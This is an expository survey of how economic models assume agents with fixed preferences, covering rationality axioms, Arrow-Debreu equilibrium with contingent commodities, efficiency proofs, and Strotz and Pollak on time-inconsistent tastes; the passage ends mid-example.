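# The rational agent with fixed preferences: how economic models assume it and what the assumption leaves out

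## What it means for preferences to be fixed from the outset

In economics, a rational agent ranks the available options and chooses the highest-ranked one. Most economic models also treat this ranking as fixed, meaning that the agent has it before any trading or planning begins and nothing that happens in the economy changes it. Economists use this agent both to predict what people will do when prices or laws change and to judge whether the change leaves them better off. The Arrow-Debreu model of the 1950s, in which everyone signs contracts at the start for every future date and contingency, relies most heavily on fixed preferences. People do change their minds about what they want, and there is a long dispute over how much this matters to the theory.

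### Rankings and the numbers that represent them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* treats a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "agent A prefers X to Y", which differs from a liking for one thing alone and from a claim that X is objectively better. An agent's preference relation is the ranking these comparisons make up. Economists write x ≽ y when the agent prefers x to y or is indifferent between them. The preference is strict if x ≽ y holds but y ≽ x does not, and the agent is indifferent if both hold.

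*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a book chapter on the economist's model of choice, gives the example of Yolanda, who prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries. Her preferences are rational in the textbook sense if they meet two conditions. Completeness requires that for every pair of options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both, so Yolanda must be able to compare any two of the fruits. Transitivity requires that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z, so she must also prefer cherries to strawberries. For each pair, a person can prefer one fruit, prefer the other, or be indifferent, which gives 27 possible patterns across the three pairs. Only 13 are transitive, and these are exactly the patterns that Yolanda could write as a list from best to worst, with tied fruits on the same line.

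A utility function assigns a number to each option so that a more preferred option gets a higher number: u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. For cherries, blueberries and strawberries, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 7 and −4. Both functions work equally well because only the order of the numbers matters. Saying that Yolanda maximises utility means that she ranks no available option above the one she takes. Utility in this sense is not an amount of pleasure, and she does not choose cherries because they give her more utility.

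The utility numbers mean more once the options include gambles. Suppose Yolanda is indifferent between blueberries for certain and a ticket that gives her cherries with a probability of 80 per cent and strawberries otherwise. If cherries have a utility of 1 and strawberries 0, blueberries have a utility of 0.8, the average of the two weighted by their probabilities. This is expected utility, a method that Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944. It needs further assumptions about preferences between gambles, but it makes differences in utility comparable. For Yolanda, the difference between blueberries and cherries is a quarter of the difference between strawberries and blueberries.

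With infinitely many options, completeness and transitivity no longer guarantee that a utility function exists. The chapter with Yolanda's fruits also describes Helen, who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and looks at acceleration only to break ties. If both qualities vary continuously, her ranking is complete and transitive, yet no utility function fits it. Each level of fuel efficiency would need its own stretch of numbers that overlaps no other, and the number line cannot contain that many. The standard theorem, in the version that the economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1959, excludes such cases by requiring continuity, which means roughly that a tiny change in an option must not suddenly reverse a preference.

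The best-known argument for transitivity concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. Economists call this a money pump. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, a survey of economic work on unstable preferences, reports two replies. The collector may foresee the loss and stop trading, and competition between dealers may protect her even if she does not.

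### The five ingredients

Completeness and transitivity describe a ranking at one moment, but not where it came from, how long it lasts or what it can be used for. An agent with fixed preferences has preferences that are exogenous, stable, complete and authoritative, and its ability to reason is already formed. A real person can lack any one of these features and still have the others.

Preferences are exogenous when nothing in the model causes them, and endogenous when something in the model does. If a family moves abroad for work and grows fond of the local food, its preferences are endogenous in any model that includes the labour market. Bowles (1998) argued in *Endogenous Preferences* that markets and other institutions generally shape tastes and values.

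Preferences are stable if they stay the same over time, and exogenous if something outside the model determines them. They can have one property without the other. Appetites change with age for reasons that most economic models leave out, so they are exogenous but unstable. If advertising creates a taste that people then keep, that taste is endogenous, even though it is stable from then on.

Completeness fails when a person cannot rank two options and does not regard them as equal either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who might be unable to rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. A small bonus would decide the matter for someone who was indifferent, but adding ten dollars to one side is unlikely to decide it for someone who cannot compare the two. Some gaps in a ranking close with reflection, because the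 person may have a full ranking that they have not yet worked out. Others could close in several ways, or may never close. Many everyday choices do not require completeness. For example, a diner who knows that they want the soup does not need to rank the other four starters.

Economists treat preferences as authoritative when they use them to judge whether outcomes are good or bad for the agent. In welfare economics, the branch that evaluates policies, a person is better off when they get something they rank higher. This goes wrong when someone prefers a drink because they do not know it is poisonous. It can also go wrong when the person is well informed, because, as the economist Amartya Sen pointed out, people sometimes choose out of commitment to a principle or a tradition. The ranking that predicts their choices then does not measure how well off they are. The standard theory places almost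 no limits on what a person may want. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Peter, who prefers a side serving of mouse droppings to carrots. This is irrational only if he also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy.

Economic models also assume that an agent with fixed preferences knows every possible state of the world (a full description of everything uncertain that the agent cannot control), knows which actions are open, and can compute the best plan. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, in *Preference Change*, object that several kinds of decision problem do not come with all states and actions laid out in advance, and that preferences can change when an unforeseen possibility comes to light. Calculation also takes effort, and a chess player who knows the rules and wants only to win still cannot find the best move in most positions. Herbert Simon proposed in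 1955 that people may settle for an option that is good enough instead of examining every alternative. If the agent tries to optimise the effort as well, then, as Jacobs explains, it must think about how much to think, and then about how much thought to give that decision, without end.

An agent with fixed preferences need not be selfish. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker noted in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013) that many models with fixed preferences include concern for others. The agent can also choose different things at different times without a change in preferences. The description of each option has to include "everything that matters to the agent", in Kenneth Arrow's phrase, so coffee with breakfast and beer on a hot afternoon can both be near the top of the same ranking.

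Describing options too finely makes it possible to explain away inconsistent preferences. Suppose Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. These preferences violate transitivity, but the violation disappears if "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as different options. The philosopher John Broome proposes counting outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. That works, but it adds a judgement about good reasons to a theory that otherwise excludes such judgements.

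### Three reasons why behaviour changes

When someone switches from one product to another, the cause may be new information, new prices or constraints, or a new fundamental preference. A fundamental preference is one that a person does not derive from other preferences and beliefs. Someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because they believe it prevents cavities has only a derived preference for it. If they lose that belief, they may switch brands, though they care about their teeth as much as before.

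A change in prices can change what people choose without changing their preferences. The English economist Alfred Marshall, whose *Principles of Economics* first appeared in 1890, observed that a failed coffee harvest would raise the prices people will pay for tea. They may rank combinations of tea and coffee just as before, but some can no longer afford the combination they used to choose. A ranking changes only when a fundamental preference does, as when someone who used to find jazz tiresome comes to love it.

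An observer who sees only purchases may be unable to tell a change in preferences from a change in information or available options. Suppose Maria buys coffee every morning in January and tea every morning in February, with the same income and at the same prices. Her purchases would look the same whether she had read that coffee was spoiling her sleep, the café that made it well had closed, or she had stopped liking the taste.

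More receipts would not necessarily show whether Maria's preferences are stable, because nobody can observe preferences directly. Jacobs points out that a test of whether preferences are stable has to assume that people choose rationally, and vice versa. If Maria's choices over a year look inconsistent, her preferences may have changed or she may have chosen irrationally. She may also have picked y over x, despite preferring x, because she wrongly believed x was not on offer. A theorist can fit a stable ranking to any sequence of choices afterwards, by adding to the utility function whatever else changed at the time or by assuming that some unobserved factor changed. George Stigler and Gary Becker built a research programme on such explanations from 1977.

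Other evidence can help rule out some explanations. A researcher can ask Maria why she stopped drinking coffee, show her that the article about sleep was wrong, or wait for the café to reopen. If she goes back to coffee, her fundamental preference probably never changed. Bowles suggests a related test for the influence of institutions. If an institution has changed people's preferences and not just their incentives, the new preferences should help explain what they do in other settings. This test cannot fully separate preferences from information, because people also carry what they learn into other settings. They may even absorb information without noticing, and then they cannot say whether they have learned something or come to want something else.

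### From Hobbes to tastes as data

The practice of treating people as fully formed adults is older than economics. In *De Cive*, a treatise on government that appeared in English in 1651, Hobbes asked readers to consider men as if they had just "sprung out of the earth" like mushrooms, fully grown and with no obligations to one another. Bowles sees this image as an early form of the axiom of exogenous preferences, which he says is as old as liberal political philosophy.

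Hobbes used the image for a narrower purpose. *Of Mushrooms and Method*, a study of history and the family in his political thought, argues that he wanted to explain political authority without appealing to fathers or the past. Rival theorists derived the power of kings from that of fathers, whereas Hobbes based it on the consent of the ruled. He also held that history could supply examples but not proofs. In the preface to *De Cive*, he compares his method to taking a watch apart to understand its wheels.

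The people Hobbes imagines springing up like mushrooms lack, above all, obligations. The analogy also bears on their tastes, because the same deductive method committed Hobbes to a static picture of human psychology, while Bernard Mandeville and Jean-Jacques Rousseau later described how life in society changes human psychology. Hobbes knew that real people do not begin life as fully formed adults, and his preface grants that they do not get "their education and use of reason from nature".

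Marshall treated tastes as fixed only at a given moment. His law of diminishing marginal utility holds that the more of a thing a person already has, the less benefit a further unit brings. The tea drinker in his example buys 6 pounds a year at 50 pence a pound, 10 pounds at 24 pence and 13 pounds at 17 pence. Good music seems to be an exception, since the more of it people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Marshall replied that the law allows no time for a person's character or tastes to change, and that the music lover is "not the same at the beginning as at the end". He accepted that tastes change over longer periods, and he treated demand in general the same way. When custom changes or a rival product is invented, the economist must draw up a new list of prices.

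Economists gradually came to treat tastes as given, a starting point that the theory does not explain. Most had previously held that a person prefers X to Y because X yields more pleasure. Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909 criticised this view. Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. The ranking became the basic notion and was no longer explained by quantities of pleasure. John Hicks and Roy Allen took the argument further in 1934. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and dropping mental states altogether, but most economists did not follow him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

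In a 1971 passage that Jacobs quotes, Milton Friedman defended the practice as a division of labour in which economists trace the consequences of any given set of wants and psychologists study how wants form. This gives economists a reason to leave the question to others, but no reason to think that wants stay the same or that the economy plays no part in forming them.

### The yardstick

Von Weizsäcker has another explanation for why economists held on so firmly to fixed preferences. They wanted to judge an economy by the preferences of the individuals in it, without a collective verdict on which goods are worth having. He calls this approach normative individualism. It requires preferences to be independent of the economy. If preferences depend on what the economy supplies, using them to judge it is like measuring a table with a rod whose length varies with the table's.

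A person who is used to one basket of goods, A, may prefer it to another, B, but come to prefer B after getting used to it. A policy that replaces A with B then leaves the person worse off by their earlier preferences and better off by their later ones, and neither set of preferences is enough to decide which judgment should count.

Von Weizsäcker offers this as his belief about economists' motives, and it fits welfare economists better than forecasters. A forecaster who wrongly assumes fixed tastes makes a bad forecast and can revise the model, so convenience and Friedman's division of labour may be enough to explain why forecasters make the assumption. A welfare economist who gives it up risks losing the only standard that normative individualism allows. Von Weizsäcker does not think this loss is inevitable, because preferences that change with the situation being evaluated could still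 serve as a standard if we knew how they changed. He proposes a rule that people resist change but, once it has happened, adapt to the new position and resist leaving it.

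## Arrow and Debreu: every contract signed at the start, 1951–1959

In the 1870s the French economist Léon Walras described the economy as a system of equations in which the demand for every good equals its supply, but he never showed conclusively that the equations have a solution. Arrow and Debreu proved that they do, under stated assumptions about people's preferences and firms' technology, in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1954). Three years earlier each of them had separately proved that the solution is Pareto efficient, which means that no other feasible arrangement would make someone better off, by their own preferences, without making someone else worse off. Once Arrow had added uncertainty, the model could cover the whole future. People in it trade once, at the start, and afterwards only deliver what they promised.

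### The same apple in different weather

Economists had already made the delivery date part of the definition of a good. Geanakoplos, in *Kenneth Arrow's Contributions to General Equilibrium*, credits John Hicks, and perhaps Irving Fisher before him, with treating an apple today and an apple next year as two goods with two prices. If an apple today costs £1 and a promise of an apple next year costs 80p, payable now, then someone who gives up one apple today can get 1.25 apples next year. The relative price of the two goods therefore gives a real interest rate of 25 per cent. Arrow and Debreu also counted apples in different places as different goods, so the same equations cover trade between countries.

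The next step was to add the state of the world. Arrow (1964) did this in *The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing*, which he first read in Paris in May 1952 and published in French in 1953. He treated a good delivered in one state as different from the same good delivered in another. In Geanakoplos's example, a New York apple is a different good depending on how much snow is falling in Paris. The snow doesn't affect the apple and matters only because two people can make a contract that depends on it. Often, though, the state does change what a good is worth. Safra (2018), in *Contingent Commodities*, gives the examples of an umbrella on a wet or dry day and ice cream in hot or cold weather.

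A contingent commodity is a good to be delivered at a specified place and date only if a specified state of the world occurs. The buyer pays at the start whether or not that state occurs, as with fire insurance. Someone who wants an umbrella on a certain day whatever the weather buys one claim for rain and another for no rain, and pays the sum of the two prices.

Debreu developed the same idea in *Economics under uncertainty* (Debreu 1983, the English version). He pointed out that the existing results about equilibrium and efficiency carry over without any change of form, because only the meaning of "commodity" has changed. The theory does not need probabilities. Any views people have about how likely rain is will affect which claims they prefer, but the mathematics uses only the preferences. Debreu admitted that no markets exist for commodities defined in this way, but replied that economists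 were used to assuming futures markets for all goods, although very few of those exist either.

### The event tree

When there are several dates, people learn the state of the world gradually. *Arrow-Debreu Equilibrium* (2018), a set of University of Pittsburgh lecture slides, explains this with two coin tosses. The four states are two heads, heads then tails, tails then heads, and two tails. At date 0, all four are possible. At date 1, people know the result of the first toss, which leaves two possible states. At date 2, they know which state has occurred.

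This can be drawn as a tree with one node at date 0, two at date 1 and four at date 2. Each node is a dated event, meaning a date and the states still possible at that date. A contract for delivery at date 1 can depend on the first toss but not on the second, because nobody knows its result yet. With 100 goods and seven nodes, there are 700 contracts to trade.

The shape of the tree depends on what people can observe as well as on what can happen. Suppose they learn nothing after the first toss and only the total number of heads at date 2. They cannot tell heads-then-tails from tails-then-heads, so no contract can treat the two differently, and the tree shrinks to five nodes.

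All trade takes place at the first node of the event tree, before anyone learns which events will occur. Each person must therefore know the whole tree at the start and decide then what they want at every node.

### One budget for a whole life

Number the states from 1 to S and the goods from 1 to C, and let p(s,c) be the price, payable now, of one unit of good c in state s. If a person claims the amount x(s,c) of each good in each state, their budget constraint is

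Σ p(s,c) · x(s,c) ≤ y,

where the sum runs over every state and every good, and y is the person's income. There is only one such constraint for each person. In Arrow and Debreu's model, income comes from selling the goods a person owns at the start, from wages and from a share of firms' profits, all valued at today's prices. A farmer can sell part of a good harvest ten years ahead and use the money to buy bread in case next year's harvest fails. A year or a state in which spending exceeds earnings causes no difficulty, provided that the lifetime total balances.

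Everyone takes prices as given. Arrow and Debreu define an equilibrium as a set of prices, production plans and consumption plans that meets four conditions:

1. Each firm chooses the production plan that earns the most profit at those prices.
2. Each consumer chooses a plan that they rank at least as high as any other they can afford.
3. No price is negative, and at least one is positive.
4. Demand does not exceed supply for any good, and a good whose supply exceeds demand has a price of zero, like air.

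Only relative prices matter, because doubling every price also doubles every income. Arrow and Debreu therefore scale prices so that they add up to 1.

### What the existence theorem assumes

For their theorem, Arrow and Debreu assume that a utility function can represent each consumer's preferences, so those preferences are complete and transitive. They also assume that preferences are continuous and that, for every plan, there is another the consumer would prefer. Finally, they assume that preferences are convex, meaning that a consumer who prefers plan x to plan x′ also prefers any mixture of the two to x′. In symbols, if u(x) > u(x′) and 0 < t < 1, then u(tx + (1 − t)x′) > u(x′).

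Continuity excludes rankings like Helen's ranking of cars. Suppose two people each own one apple and one banana, and both rank bundles by the quantity of apples, looking at bananas only to break ties. Then no prices clear both markets. If bananas are free, both people want more bananas than there are. If bananas have a price, both want to sell their bananas to buy more apple, but neither will sell any apple.

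With contingent commodities, convexity becomes an assumption about risk. A mixture of the plans "everything if it rains" and "everything if it is sunny" provides something in both kinds of weather. Arrow showed that people who maximise expected utility must be risk-averse if their preferences are to be convex whatever probabilities they assign. Being risk-averse here means never preferring an even gamble between two bundles to the average of the two.

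Arrow illustrated the point with two people who like risk and who share 1 unit of a good in one state and 2 units in the other. If claims on the two states have different prices, both people buy only the cheaper claim. If the prices are equal, each spends their whole income on claims to one state, and the markets clear only if one person has an income of 1 and the other 2. When the English translation appeared, Arrow added a footnote calling this part of his analysis misleading. Michael Farrell and Jerome Rothenberg had since shown that an economy with many small consumers can have an equilibrium without convexity. Border's notes, *(Non)-Existence of Walrasian Equilibrium*, give examples in which one condition fails and no equilibrium exists, but he similarly warns that this does not make every condition necessary.

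The theorem also relies on assumptions about what people own and what firms can do. In its first version, everyone starts with some of every good to sell, so that each person has something of value at any equilibrium prices. Arrow and Debreu called this assumption "clearly unrealistic". A second version requires only that everyone can supply some kind of labour that is useful in producing goods people want. Both versions exclude increasing returns to scale, where doubling a firm's inputs more than doubles its output.

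Arrow and Debreu based their proof on John Nash's 1950 theorem about games, which guarantees a combination of moves that no player would gain from by changing only their own move. In their game, consumers choose plans within their budgets and firms choose production plans. Debreu added a fictitious player who sets prices to maximize the total value of excess demand. Since nobody spends more than their income, this total can never be above zero. If demand for some good exceeded supply, the price-setter could raise the total above zero by making that good the only one with a positive price. So no good is in excess demand at the solution of the game. Their proof does not establish that there is only one equilibrium, or that an economy starting with other prices would reach one.

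### Why equilibrium is efficient

Earlier proofs of efficiency used calculus and assumed that everyone consumes some of every good. According to Geanakoplos, Arrow saw the problem with this assumption during a talk on housing by the economist Franco Modigliani. Most people live in one kind of house and consume none of the others. Arrow soon found a proof without the assumption, and Debreu found the same proof independently.

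The proof is easiest to follow in an economy without firms. Suppose some other allocation leaves at least one person better off than at the equilibrium and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, the new bundle of anyone who is better off must cost more than their income, because otherwise they would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least their income. If it cost less, they could have bought it and used the money left over to get something they liked even more.

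Together, the new bundles cost more than everyone's combined income. That income equals the value of all the goods in the economy, so the new allocation would need more goods than there are. It is therefore impossible, and the equilibrium is Pareto efficient.

This argument does not require convexity, but proving the converse does. The converse is that any efficient allocation can arise as an equilibrium if people start with suitable incomes, and Arrow extended this result to uncertainty in 1953. Neither result concerns fairness. If one person owns everything and wants all of it, the equilibrium is efficient even though everyone else has nothing.

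The proof depends on a market for every good and on people who care only about their own bundles. It also uses the same preference ranking to explain why a person did not buy another bundle and to determine whether that bundle would have made them better off.

### Rain and sun

Suppose an economy has one good, two people and two equally likely states, rain and sun. Rosa will own 10 units if it rains and 2 if it is sunny. Sam will own 2 if it rains and 10 if it is sunny. Each has logarithmic utility, so someone who consumes r units in rain and s units in sun has an expected utility of ½ ln r + ½ ln s. Each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, so both are risk-averse.

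Suppose a claim on one unit if it rains costs p, and a claim on one unit if it is sunny costs 1 − p. Rosa's income is the value of what she owns, 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p. Sam's is 2p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 8p.

At the best affordable plan, the last pound spent on rain claims adds as much expected utility as the last pound spent on sun claims. For Rosa and Sam this means that

½ / (p · r) = ½ / ((1 − p) · s).

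Therefore p · r = (1 − p) · s, so each of them spends half their income on each kind of claim. Rosa demands (1 + 4p)/p units in rain and Sam demands (5 − 4p)/p, for a total of 6/p. There are 12 units in rain, so p = ½ and both kinds of claim cost ½.

At these prices Rosa's income is 6. She spends 3 on rain claims and 3 on sun claims, which gives her 6 units in either weather. Sam's figures are the same. To reach this outcome, Rosa promises Sam 4 units if it rains, and Sam promises Rosa 4 units if it is sunny. Without the trade, each would face a gamble between 10 and 2 units, which they value the same as getting √20, or about 4.5, units for certain.

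If it rains, Rosa has to hand over 4 of her 10 units and gets nothing in return that day. She would rather keep them, but the model assumes everyone honours their contracts.

Prices depend on how likely each state is and on the total amount of goods in it. If rain were three times as likely as sun, rain claims would cost ¾ and sun claims ¼. Rosa, who owns most of the goods in the likelier state, would have 8 units in either weather, and Sam would have 4. If instead the odds stayed even but Sam owned only 4 units in sun, sun claims would cost twice as much as rain claims. Rosa would then consume 7 units in rain and 3.5 in sun, and Sam 5 and 2.5. Trade cannot remove the risk when one state has fewer goods in total. The HET Website's *Equilibrium with State-Contingent Markets* explains that efficient risk-sharing between two risk-averse people then leaves each of them with some of it.

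### Securities now, goods later

Arrow recognised that people share risks by holding securities that pay money, rather than claims on particular goods, and buy goods when they need them. He therefore considered a second scheme, with one security for each state. An Arrow security for rain pays one unit of money if it rains and nothing otherwise. Once people know the state, they collect what they are owed and buy goods for immediate delivery on what are called spot markets.

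Trading securities first and goods later can produce the same allocation as trading every contingent commodity at the start. Suppose a security that pays £1 if it rains costs 50p, and an umbrella will cost £10 if it rains. Ten of these securities cost £5 and pay for one umbrella in rain, so they are equivalent to a £5 claim on an umbrella in rain. In general, the security's price multiplied by the spot price of the good must equal the price of the contingent claim. The prices of all the securities must also add up to one unit of money, because anyone who holds one of each will receive one unit whatever happens.

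With S states and C goods, trading every good in every state takes S × C markets. Arrow's scheme takes S markets for securities and only C spot markets for goods, because only one state occurs. With 1,000 states and 100 goods, the number of markets falls from 100,000 to 1,100. The scheme also needs fewer markets when there are several dates, because people need only securities that pay at the next date and can buy new ones when they get there. In the two-coin-toss example, they trade two securities before the first toss and two more before the second.

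The scheme does not reduce the number of prices that people need to know. To decide how many rain securities to buy, a person must know what every good will cost if it rains and in each of the other states. With 1,000 states and 100 goods, that is 100,000 spot prices, and people will see only the 100 for the state that occurs.

Suppose Rosa and Sam expect the good to cost £1 in either weather, and each security costs 50p. Rosa sells Sam 4 rain securities and buys 4 sun securities from him. If it is sunny and the price is £1, her £4 buys 4 units, giving her the 6 she planned. If the price is £2, it buys only 2, so she ends up with 4 and Sam has 8. With a contract for the good itself, she would have received her 4 units whatever the price.

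Magill and Quinzii, in the introduction to *Incomplete Markets*, argue that such foresight is reasonable only if people know the economy well and it does not change too much. In the early 1970s some economists dropped the requirement and let people hold almost any expectations about future prices. Almost any current price for a security was consistent with the resulting models, and much of the field returned to assuming correct foresight. Heal (2017), in *Price Uncertainty and Price-Contingent Securities*, instead treated prices themselves as uncertain, extending the classical model to traders who do not know at which prices markets will clear.

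### Where the fixed preferences enter

When people trade every contingent commodity at the start, each person's utility function covers every good in every state, so it ranks whole life plans. In the economy with 100 goods and two coin tosses, a plan is a list of 700 quantities, and the person can compare any two such lists before the first toss. The ranking includes goods they have never tried and situations they have never been in. It is given from the start, like the technology and the initial holdings. Equilibrium prices depend on it, but neither prices nor consumption can change it.

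Tastes can still vary with the state, as long as people foresee the variation. The HET Website's *The State-Preference Approach* describes utility functions that give the same good a different value in different states. Suppose Rosa knows she will care three times as much about the good when it rains. She now spends three quarters of her income on rain claims, whose price rises to 0.65, and ends up with about 8.3 units in rain and 5.1 in sun. Her preferences have not changed in the model's sense, because her ranking of plans already allowed for the difference. Someone who saw only her purchases might conclude that she thought rain was 75 per cent likely, since that belief would lead her to divide her income the same way.

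Suppose instead that Rosa's tastes change in a way she does not foresee. The economy has both tea and coffee, and she contracts for tea on rainy days, but before the rain comes she starts to prefer coffee. She still receives the tea, because markets in the model do not reopen, and her new ranking affects neither prices nor what anyone else receives. The allocation is still Pareto efficient by the rankings people had at the start. Whether it is good for Rosa depends on whether her earlier ranking is still the right standard for her. So this kind of equilibrium does not require tastes to stay the same, but the usual reading of the efficiency theorem assumes that they do when it says people end up as well off as they could be without harming anyone else.

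In Arrow's scheme with securities, the equilibrium itself depends on stable tastes, because people choose goods again once they know the state. He proved by contradiction that they will buy what they planned. Suppose that, when it rains, someone can afford a bundle with higher utility than the one they planned to buy. They could have included that bundle in their original plan at no extra cost, which would have raised their expected utility. But they had already chosen the plan with the highest expected utility they could afford, so there can be no such bundle.

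This argument works only if people shop with the same utility function they used to plan. If Rosa now prefers coffee, she will spend her money on coffee. If many others have changed in the same way, coffee will cost more than anyone expected and tea will cost less. Even people whose tastes haven't changed will then be able to buy more or less with their securities than they had planned. To foresee prices correctly, people must therefore foresee other people's tastes correctly.

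### Equilibrium without a complete ranking

Arrow and Debreu's proof uses utility functions, but later economists found that equilibrium can exist without them. According to the HET Website's *Incomplete and Intransitive Preferences*, Andreu Mas-Colell made the breakthrough in 1974, and several alternative proofs followed. *Equilibrium in abstract economies without ordered preferences* (Shafer and Sonnenschein, 1975) gives a four-page proof that covers games as well as markets.

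They describe an agent by the options that the agent strictly prefers to their current choice. In equilibrium, none of these options is available. This is less demanding than choosing the best option from a complete ranking. Someone who cannot rank a house by the sea against a house in the city can be in equilibrium with either, as long as they can't afford anything they prefer to the one they have. The preferences can even run in a circle, like the stamp collector's, if they meet two conditions. The set of preferred options must not change abruptly when choices change slightly, and the current choice must not be a mixture of options that the agent prefers to it.

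In place of utility, the proof uses a score that depends on what everyone is currently choosing. An option scores zero if the agent does not prefer it to their current choice. Otherwise its score measures its distance from the boundary where the preference would disappear. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees a combination of choices in which each agent's choice is one of their highest-scoring available options, or a mixture of several. If an agent preferred some available option to that choice, all the highest-scoring options would have positive scores, so the agent would prefer all of them to the current choice. The current choice would then be a mixture of options preferred to it, which the second condition rules out.

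The set of options a person prefers can depend on everyone's choices, and therefore on the whole allocation. Bhowmik and Yannelis (2024), in *Equilibria in Abstract Economies with a Continuum of Agents*, report that Shafer applied the theorem to markets in 1976, proving that an equilibrium exists even if preferences are incomplete or intransitive and depend on prices and on what other people consume. The theorem covers a finite number of people and goods, and later work extended it to infinitely many. The theorem does not describe someone whose tastes develop over a lifetime, because preferences and choices are settled together in a single round of trade.

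Efficiency does not require a complete or transitive ranking either. If everyone strictly preferred the bundle they would get under some other allocation, each of those bundles would cost more than that person's income, and the total would again exceed the value of all available goods. In 1979 Vincy Fon and Yoshihiko Otani extended the efficiency theorems to such preferences.

The efficiency result can fail, however, when people care about what others consume. Suppose Rosa buys a loudspeaker that keeps Sam awake, and she would leave it in its box in exchange for some of his bread. Both would be better off with this trade. The proof assumes that anything Sam prefers must cost more than he can afford, but his new bundle contains less bread and so costs less than his old one. Arrow later traced losses of this kind to missing markets, in this case a market where Sam could buy quiet from Rosa.

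Preferences that depend on prices raise a different problem. Suppose people want a perfume partly because it is expensive. Shafer's theorem can still establish that an equilibrium exists, in which nobody prefers another bundle they could afford at the prices they face. If we hold people's tastes fixed at those prices, and they care only about their own bundles, the proof of efficiency still works. But under another allocation the perfume might be cheap, and people might then reverse their ranking of the two allocations. The proof gives no reason to use one ranking rather than the other, a difficulty von Weizsäcker illustrated with his measuring rod.

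## What happens to the plan when tastes change, 1955–1981

Textbooks usually say that markets in Arrow and Debreu's model never need to reopen. The usual reason, given in HET Website's *Sequence Economies*, is that the first day's trading leaves an efficient allocation, so no two people could both gain from a further exchange. This assumes that people judge later exchanges by the preferences they had on the first day.

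Suppose Rosa and Sam have traded every claim at date 0, and at date 1, when it rains, they find a swap that both would like. They could have written that swap into their contracts at date 0, to take effect only if it rained. If they had ranked it then as they do now, including it would have made both better off, and the original allocation would not have been efficient. So no such swap can exist. The argument works only if each person's later ranking agrees with the earlier one about every outcome that is still possible. Economists call this time consistency, meaning that a plan chosen now will still be preferred when the time comes to carry it out.

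Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, state the condition under which tastes stay the same for a person who divides their income between three dates. Let U⁰(c₀, c₁, c₂) represent the person's ranking of consumption plans at date 0, and U¹(c₁, c₂ | c₀) their ranking at date 1 of what remains, given what they have already consumed. Tastes have not changed if, for every c₀, the two functions rank all pairs (c₁, c₂) in the same order. Charles Blackorby and colleagues proved in 1973 that the person will keep to the original plan at all prices and incomes exactly when this condition holds. Most models specify only U⁰ and use it again at date 1, so they meet the condition automatically.

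### Ten later or six sooner

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) considered people who give less weight to a payoff the further away it is. He concluded that if they are free to reconsider a plan, they generally will not stick to it, even if everything turns out as they expected.

Suppose someone halves the value of any future payoff, however distant. At date 0, a payoff of 6 at date 1 counts as 3 and a payoff of 10 at date 2 counts as 5, so this person plans to wait for the 10. At date 1, the 6 is immediate and counts in full, while the 10 still counts as 5, so the person takes the 6.

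λ(t) is the weight on a payoff t dates away. In this example the weights are 1, ½ and ½. At date 0, payoffs at dates 1 and 2 get equal weight, but at date 1, a payoff at date 2 gets half the weight of an immediate one. Strotz proved that people always keep to their plans only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, so that each further date of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. If k is 0.8, payoffs of 6 at date 1 and 10 at date 2 are worth 4.8 and 6.4 at date 0, and 6 and 8 at date 1. If k is 0.5, they are worth 3 and 2.5 at date 0, and 6 and 5 at date 1. The more patient person waits for the 10 and the less patient one takes the 6, but both keep to their plans, so impatience alone does not make people abandon a plan.

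Strotz also distinguished the calendar date of an event from its distance in time. He might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it was his birthday, and that reason would matter as much in March as in August. If he cared more about the champagne only because the day was getting closer, his plans could change.

It is debatable whether this is a change of taste. The person in the example follows the same rule throughout, halving whatever comes later. But their ranking of 6 at date 1 against 10 at date 2 changes, so their tastes change by Selden and Wei's definition. Strotz likewise wrote that the man of today is "a different person with a new discount function". The person could have predicted the change exactly, and nothing in the economy caused it.

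Strotz used the term spendthrifts for people who don't notice the problem and keep abandoning thrifty plans. People who do notice it can limit their future choices, which he called precommitment. In the example, the freedom to choose later is worth 3 at date 0 to a person who expects to take the 6. A locked account that pays only 7 at date 2 is worth 3.5 to them, so they would accept it, although they could have had 10 without the lock. Strotz thought this might explain why people joined Christmas savings clubs that paid little interest. He chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest from being paid sooner.

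People who cannot bind themselves to a plan can still reject every plan they would later abandon and choose the best of the rest, which Strotz called consistent planning. He supposed that most people are born overvaluing the near future and learn from their parents to discount at a constant rate. He thought this training changes some people's tastes, while others only learn to behave as if it had and still binge occasionally.

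### When foresight makes no difference

In 1968 Robert Pollak compared a naive consumer, who does not foresee that the plan will change, with a sophisticated one, who does. He found that the two consume the same amounts in one special case.

Suppose a consumer has 12 units to consume over three dates, has logarithmic utility and again gives utility at each later date half the weight of present utility. At date 0 the consumer maximises ln c₀ + ½ ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂ and plans to consume 6, 3 and 3. At date 1, with 6 units left, the consumer maximises ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂, and so consumes 4 and leaves 2. The naive consumer ends up consuming 6, 4 and 2.

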